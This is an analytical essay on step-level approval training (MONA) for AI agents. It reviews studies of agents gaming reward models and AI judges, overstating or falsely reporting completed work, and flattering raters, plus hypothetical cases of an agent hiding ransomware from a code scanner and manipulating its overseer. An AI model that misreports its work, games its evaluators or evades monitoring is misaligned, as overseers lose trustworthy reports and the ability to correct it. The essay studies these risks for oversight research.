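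Better judges may also help. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) found that a language model judge was relatively poor at detecting errors in flawed solutions, especially on harder problems. Training the judge improved its accuracy on flawed solutions by up to 15 percentage points. But the test used only existing solutions, and training a model against a judge can produce text that scores well without being correct.

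### An agent with a score for every action

In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to play a text game about household tasks. The agent might have to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet, using up to 30 commands such as "go to shelf 1". This is closer to an agent's work than writing a solution is, because the game responded to each command, while a written solution gets no response from the outside world until it is finished.

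Using 10,000 earlier attempts, a reward model learned to predict how likely each command was to lead to success. Training then favoured commands with a high predicted chance of success, without adding up later rewards. As in MONA, the foresight comes from the score for a single action. The important difference is that these scores came from observed outcomes, which MONA rules out.

After 400 training steps, the success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while the reward model's score kept rising. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to direct evidence of one-step gaming by an agent, because the agent chose actions that scored higher than their results justified. It is unclear from the figures whether the agent found a recognizable trick or drifted into situations where the reward model's predictions were poor. The agent also had no overseer to persuade, since the score was only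 a forecast of success in the game.

Choudhury also tried to detect the problem by training several reward models on different parts of the data. Disagreement between them about the agent's actions might have served as a warning, but all their scores rose together. Collecting new attempts and retraining the reward model worked better, and the success rate rose from 64.9% to 88.1% over three rounds. This remedy depends on knowing whether the agent succeeded, which is easy in a game but much harder for tasks such as writing a research report.

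### AI judges with written instructions

Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small chat model against an AI judge's written instructions. The model gave single replies, so the experiment is evidence about AI approval but not about agents.

When the judge's instructions stressed qualities such as empathy or supportiveness, 39.88% of test replies showed inappropriate agreement. The rate was 36.93% when the instructions favoured the opposite qualities and 37.89% when they were neutral. About two-thirds of the 2.95-point difference between the first two rates therefore came from stressing the qualities, and the rest from favouring their opposites.

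The difference had grown during training, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.07 after 250 and 1.66 after 500. By the end it was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. It was 3.97 points for social harmony, where the judge's instructions explicitly favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The chat model does not need to deceive a judge whose instructions already reward avoiding such corrections.

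The average effect is modest, given that the researchers picked these 20 qualities out of 3,602 because they were likely to produce it. Qualities chosen at random had effects in both directions.

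## What the chat record predicts for agents under step-level approval

Few experiments have trained agents on step-level approval, so predictions about such agents have to rely on the longer record of chat assistants. The argument runs as follows:

1. Chat RLHF is myopic training on approval.
2. It has taught models to win approval they do not deserve.
3. Step-level approval shares the features that caused this.
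4. Agents trained on step-level approval will therefore learn to game approval within single steps.

### How well the premises hold

The classic RLHF pipeline for chat is clearly myopic, but commercial developers also use automatic checks and choose between models based on how users behave over days or weeks. A bad habit in a commercial assistant may therefore have little to do with approval of single replies.

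There is good evidence that training on ratings can teach a model to game approval, but weaker evidence that it usually does. In the clearest cases, shop assistants learned to invent product features and chatbots learned to encourage harmful plans, but language models supplied the ratings in both. The evidence about ratings from people is less direct. OpenAI published no comparison showing that thumbs ratings caused the sycophancy of April 2025, and preference training changed sycophancy little in three open models. Missing passages may also explain much of the result with hurried evaluators.

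In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who discovered the missing passages, attribute the cases in real products to user feedback and doubt that ordinary training on annotators' ratings teaches models to mislead people much. If they are right, agents may do better than the chat record suggests, because developers choose overseers, as they do annotators, and can pick people with no personal stake in the answer. Chandna and colleagues still consider the risk plausible for future models and training methods, which could include step-level approval.

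The weakest part of the argument is the claim that step-level approval shares the features that led chat assistants to game approval. Chat raters often lack the time or evidence to check a reply, and they judge it before any consequences appear. MONA also requires the overseer to judge each step before its consequences appear, but how much time and evidence the overseer has depends on the design. A developer who provides good records, small steps and enough time could remove much of the problem.

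Even if all the premises hold, the conclusion is too strong. Training makes a flawed action more common only if the agent already takes it sometimes, the overseer overrates it, and no other reward cancels the difference. This follows from the formula of Shapira and colleagues, which does not refer to chat. The chat record adds evidence that real approvers overrate some things, such as confident wording and claims they cannot check.

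### Predictions that could fail

Any test needs a comparison group, because agents already exaggerate what they have done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had twelve models review collections of files and used the record of each run to see which files the agent had looked at. In 67.9% of runs, the agent had read none of the distinctive lines in at least one file. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a complete review in its final report or did not mention the gap.

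These agents show the habit even though no developer is known to have trained them on step-level approval, so finding it in an agent with such training would be little evidence that the training caused it. A useful experiment would be to take three copies of one model, train one on step-level approval and another on outcomes, and leave the third unchanged.

Gaming should be most common where the overseer cannot see the relevant evidence. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found a similar pattern in simulated customer service. Agents falsely reported success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently. But telecom tasks may differ in other ways, and Advani analyzed existing runs without training any agents on approval.

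A direct test would train two copies of an agent with the same overseer and show the overseer the test log for only one of them. The prediction fails if both copies show the same increase in false claims that the log would expose.

Gaming should also take forms familiar from chat, such as claiming success without checking, justifying actions confidently and agreeing with the overseer's plan. Agents already do the first. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied 339 claims that coding agents withdrew or corrected after a user challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, and 12.4% gave faulty technical explanations, often by presenting a guess about a cause as established. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests agents on building other agents, found that all nine unsupported final reports claimed completion.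 The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial work or failure.

Some evidence also suggests that approval training can strengthen the habit. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that one model trained against an AI judge increasingly claimed that its replies met the judge's criteria, even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing. The judge could give such replies high scores. The team then regraded them, requiring a supporting quotation for each criterion and removing credit when the quotation was missing or was only a heading.

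Confident justifications can also mislead AI judges. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) describes a web agent that had to open a particular product's page but opened the wrong one. The agent stated in its reasoning that it had identified the right item, and the judge accepted the claim.

There is no evidence on whether agents learn to agree with the overseer's plan, but MONA gives a reason to expect that they will. In the safest version of approval that Farquhar and colleagues describe, the overseer imagines how they would finish the task themselves and approves an action if it would help them do that. If their plan is mistaken, an action that fits it can get more approval than one that corrects it. Researchers could test this by showing an agent the same flawed plan, presented either as the overseer's or as a stranger's. This part of the prediction fails if training does not make the agent less likely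 to object when the plan is presented as the overseer's.

The broader prediction about form would be wrong if trained agents understated their work as often as they overstated it, or if they mostly learned tricks that no person would fall for. *ScalePRM* describes such a trick, in which a model failed to solve a math problem, added a different problem with its solution, and received full marks from the reward model. This is still approval gaming, but we would not have expected it from human ratings of chat replies. Some tricks of this kind seem likely with AI overseers.

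Approval training should have a modest effect on average, with much larger effects in particular situations. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports from the same collection and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24%. Their figure is much higher partly because it includes smaller errors, such as a wrong count. It doesn't contradict the prediction of a modest average effect, because it measures how often existing agents misreport their work, not the change that approval training causes.

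It is less clear where the large effects would occur. Chandna and colleagues argue that a model has little incentive to mislead when being truthful would greatly raise its reward, which suggests that gaming should be worst on tasks the agent cannot do. This fits Ryan Greenblatt's experience, described in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), that current models oversell their work mainly on difficult or large tasks and on tasks that a program cannot easily check. But Advani found higher rates of false success on easier tasks, where agents claimed to have finished after exploring very little. The prediction would fail if approval training raised false claims by about the same amount on every kind of task, including those that the overseer can easily check.

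More optimization should worsen only behaviour with a positive reward gap. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares models trained to hold different beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model from late in reinforcement learning was more sensitive to these beliefs than an earlier version, and its rate of broken promises fell to 9% when it believed that the grader explicitly rewarded honesty. Further training had therefore made its honesty depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded, rather than making it dishonest everywhere.

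A flaw that became steadily more common in situations where the overseer scores it below the alternatives would be evidence against this prediction. Someone defending the prediction could always attribute the increase to spillover from other situations or to a few unusually high scores. Researchers could limit such excuses by measuring the scores in each situation before training and announcing which flaws they expect to become more common.

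### A coding agent reports that a fix is complete

Suppose a program fails because its database tables are missing. An agent edits the start-up code, runs the tests, and then reports on its work, each as a separate action. Yang and colleagues describe a real case like this, in which the agent wrote that its change "ensures tables exist". After a restart, the user saw the same errors because the routine discarded every database command it was supposed to run.

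In this example, the agent can write one of two reports about the same unsuccessful work. The careful report describes the edit and the test results, and adds that nobody has started the program with an empty database. The bold report states that the fix is complete. An overseer who sees only the report gives the bold version 0.8 points and the careful one 0.5, because a finished fix sounds more useful. These scores are invented. If the agent starts out writing the bold report 30% of the time, training at β = 2 raises this to 44%.

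Now the overseer also sees the test log, which shows that two tests failed. The bold report gets 0.1 points and the careful one 0.6, so the same training lowers the share of bold reports to 14%. MONA allows this because the test results came before the report and are not a consequence of it. But the overseer had to approve the original edit before anyone knew the results.

The log helps only if the overseer compares it with the report. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested an AI judge with 14 billion parameters on a simulated support desk. Some faults, such as a refund without the required eligibility check, left the agent's final reply unchanged. When the judge saw only the customer's request and the reply, it flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the matching faultless runs just as often. When it saw every step and was told to check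 each one, it flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of 100 faultless ones.

The same judge was much worse at detecting false claims in the reply itself. Mohammadi took correct runs and added one of four invented promises to each. The judge caught one of these promises all eight times it appeared, but caught the other three in only one of 42 runs. In one of the runs it missed, the agent said it had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record.

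An overseer with a blind spot like this can shift the gaming to other claims without reducing it much. Suppose half of the agent's bold reports contradict the log, for instance by saying that all tests pass. The other half make claims the log doesn't support, for instance that the tables will exist at start-up when no test covers an empty database. The overseer gives the contradictory reports 0.1 points, but believes the others and gives them 0.8. Careful reports still get 0.6.

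| Kind of report | Share before training | Share after training at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 70% | 71.5% |
| Bold, contradicts the log | 15% | 5.6% |
| Bold, goes beyond the log | 15% | 22.9% |

The total share of bold reports barely changes, from 30% to 28.5%, but four in five of them are now the kind this overseer believes.

Claims that go beyond the evidence are common in real work. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but it had sent the changes to the wrong repository, so the user's request was still unfinished.

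A developer can look for such a weakness before training any agent. Yang and colleagues suggest having the overseer score an overstated report, a faithful one and an excessively hedged one, all describing the same record of work. The differences between the average scores would give the reward gaps directly. The hedged report matters because an overseer who penalizes only false claims would teach the agent to leave out real progress.

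### How actions differ from replies

An agent's actions leave records that an overseer can check. Smyth and colleagues could tell from tool records whether an agent had looked at a file, without asking a person or a model to judge. A chat rater who reads a confident claim about a rare drug usually has no comparable record to check.

An AI overseer can also read far more of the record than a person with three minutes. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the work records and asked it to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them. With detailed instructions based on common kinds of false report, it found 87%, and about nine in ten of its flags were correct. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports accuracies of about 86 to 92% for AI judges of phone agents, on benchmarks not used to choose the judge.

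Older judges did much worse in Advani's customer-service test, which measured how often a judge ranked a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing would score 50%, and none of the five judge models exceeded 65%, even with the full record and the task's exact requirements. Confident closing messages misled them. The newest models in that test date from 2025, so some of the difference from GPT-6 Astra probably reflects progress, though the tasks also differ.

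All these figures come from agents that had not trained against the judge. Yang and colleagues warn that optimizing against an imperfect detector may teach agents to evade it. Advani found that a simple classifier based on word patterns scored 83%, beating the AI judges, but an agent trained against it could learn to avoid those patterns.

AI judges also reject some real successes. The phone judges sometimes did this because the screen did not show the result, for example after an internal setting had changed. An agent trained on their approval would have reason to add steps that only make its success visible, which Lang and colleagues call overjustification.

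An overseer has a harder job than a chat rater because the overseer must forecast the effects of each step. For example, rewriting a working part of a program may save hours later or achieve nothing. The overseer's estimate then depends heavily on the agent's explanation of why the change is useful.

Making the steps smaller only partly solves this. A single changed line is easy to read, but its value may depend on the next fifty lines. A larger step shows more of the plan but gives the agent more room to hide a mistake. An agent that sets the size of its own steps may also choose large ones. In one variant of the mathematical training by Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, the scoring rewarded fewer steps, and the model eventually wrote everything as one extremely long step.

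MONA also rules out the feedback that would most easily expose a bad forecast, such as the hindsight ratings in the shop experiment. Farquhar and colleagues discuss that method, but for future superhuman systems they prefer to base approval on foresight and deal with single-step hacks by other means.

A developer could still audit the overseer by checking later how a sample of approved actions turned out. But if the developer then corrects the overseer and continues training, outcomes influence approval again, though less directly than when the overseer waits for the result of each action. No experiment has yet shown how much of this influence MONA can tolerate. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* identifies the similar problem of building learned approval with enough foresight to be useful without making reward hacking possible again.

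For routine programming with good tests and a capable AI overseer, the advantages of checkable records probably outweigh these difficulties, and predictions from the chat record probably overstate the risk. For open-ended work such as planning research, checkable records give overseers little help in judging whether a step is wise, and overseers may be in a worse position than chat raters.

### Why MONA's authors accept single-step hacking

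Farquhar and colleagues argue that developers should prefer single-step to multi-step hacking because there are far more possible sequences of actions than single actions, and because early actions can undermine the evaluation of later ones. A long plan can also lead to situations no one has seen before, where nobody can tell whether a strange action is brilliant or harmful.

They give the example of an agent trained to make money that discovers it can send ransomware. Its developers scan all outgoing code, so ordinary reinforcement learning might teach the agent to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent would get no extra approval for compressing the code, because compression would not make the plan look better to the overseer. This holds even if the overseer has never thought about compressed code.

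The protection disappears if the deception itself makes an action look more useful. Compressing the code does not raise approval, but describing the same program as a routine backup tool might. The MONA paper therefore recommends combining the method with scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people evaluate work they could not judge well alone. It also advises keeping each step well below the size that could do unacceptable damage by itself.

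This position is reasonable, and the chat record does not refute it. Flattery and false reports are bad, but a developer can look for them one step at a time. The record suggests that detecting them will take real effort, since OpenAI released the April 2025 model despite its testers' doubts.

### Ngo's objections to myopic training

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whose 2020 critique Farquhar and colleagues cite, argued that myopic training puts a heavy burden on the overseer, who has to predict which actions will work, and brings no clear safety benefit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the overseer only has to recognize a good result, and the agent discovers how to reach it. To train the Go program AlphaGo myopically, its developers would have had to understand the value of each move in advance. Farquhar and colleagues concede much of this, writing that AlphaGo's "Move 37", which surprised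 top players and turned out to be excellent, would be difficult or impossible to achieve with their method, MONA.

Ngo also argued that myopic training need not produce short-sighted thinking. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval of action a in situation s. Ordinary training then favours the same actions if its reward is

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next situation and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Suppose the overseer gives an action 5 points, and the best action in the next situation 7 points. With γ at 1, the equivalent reward for the first action is 5 − 7 = −2. An ordinary agent that expects the later 7 points values the action at −2 + 7 = 5, exactly as the overseer did. An agent that has to earn approval based on long-term forecasts may therefore need to plan just as far ahead as an agent trained on outcomes.

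Ngo acknowledged that this equivalence holds only if the agent cannot influence its own training. Approval gaming is a form of such influence, so the formula does not show whether the two methods are equally safe. Ngo also agreed that if an agent could raise its own reward at some later time, ordinary training would teach it to seek out that opportunity, while myopic training would have much less of this effect. But he expected precautions to make it very unlikely that an agent would discover such an opportunity by accident.

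He also argues that approving one step at a time can reward a manipulative plan that extends over many steps. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the overseer has to judge whether each paragraph will contribute to a bestseller. To do this well, the overseer predicts the rest of the book, which contains propaganda in favour of AI. If the predicted propaganda persuades the overseer, the first paragraph gets more approval, and training rewards the manipulation. An overseer who cannot predict the book in that much detail may be safe from the propaganda, but may also be unable to train a good novelist.

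Defenders of myopic training, including one who later co-wrote the MONA paper, replied that small errors in approval are less dangerous than small errors in an ordinary reward. They pointed to a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. They argued that a person approving each action would not have approved of the circling. Ngo answered that a person watching that closely could also have corrected the ordinary reward.

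The defenders also expected the overseer to be more capable than the agent, for instance with several copies of an AI helping with each judgement. Such an overseer could more reliably predict an action's consequences and recognize manipulation, which would also reduce single-step gaming. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether developers can keep overseers more capable than the agents they train.

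Neither side claimed that myopic training would stop an agent from misleading its overseer within a single step. Ngo's point about the effort foresight takes implies that this problem will be harder to contain in practice. If foresight is difficult and results are easy to observe, developers will be tempted to let overseers wait for the results, which would give up MONA's protection.
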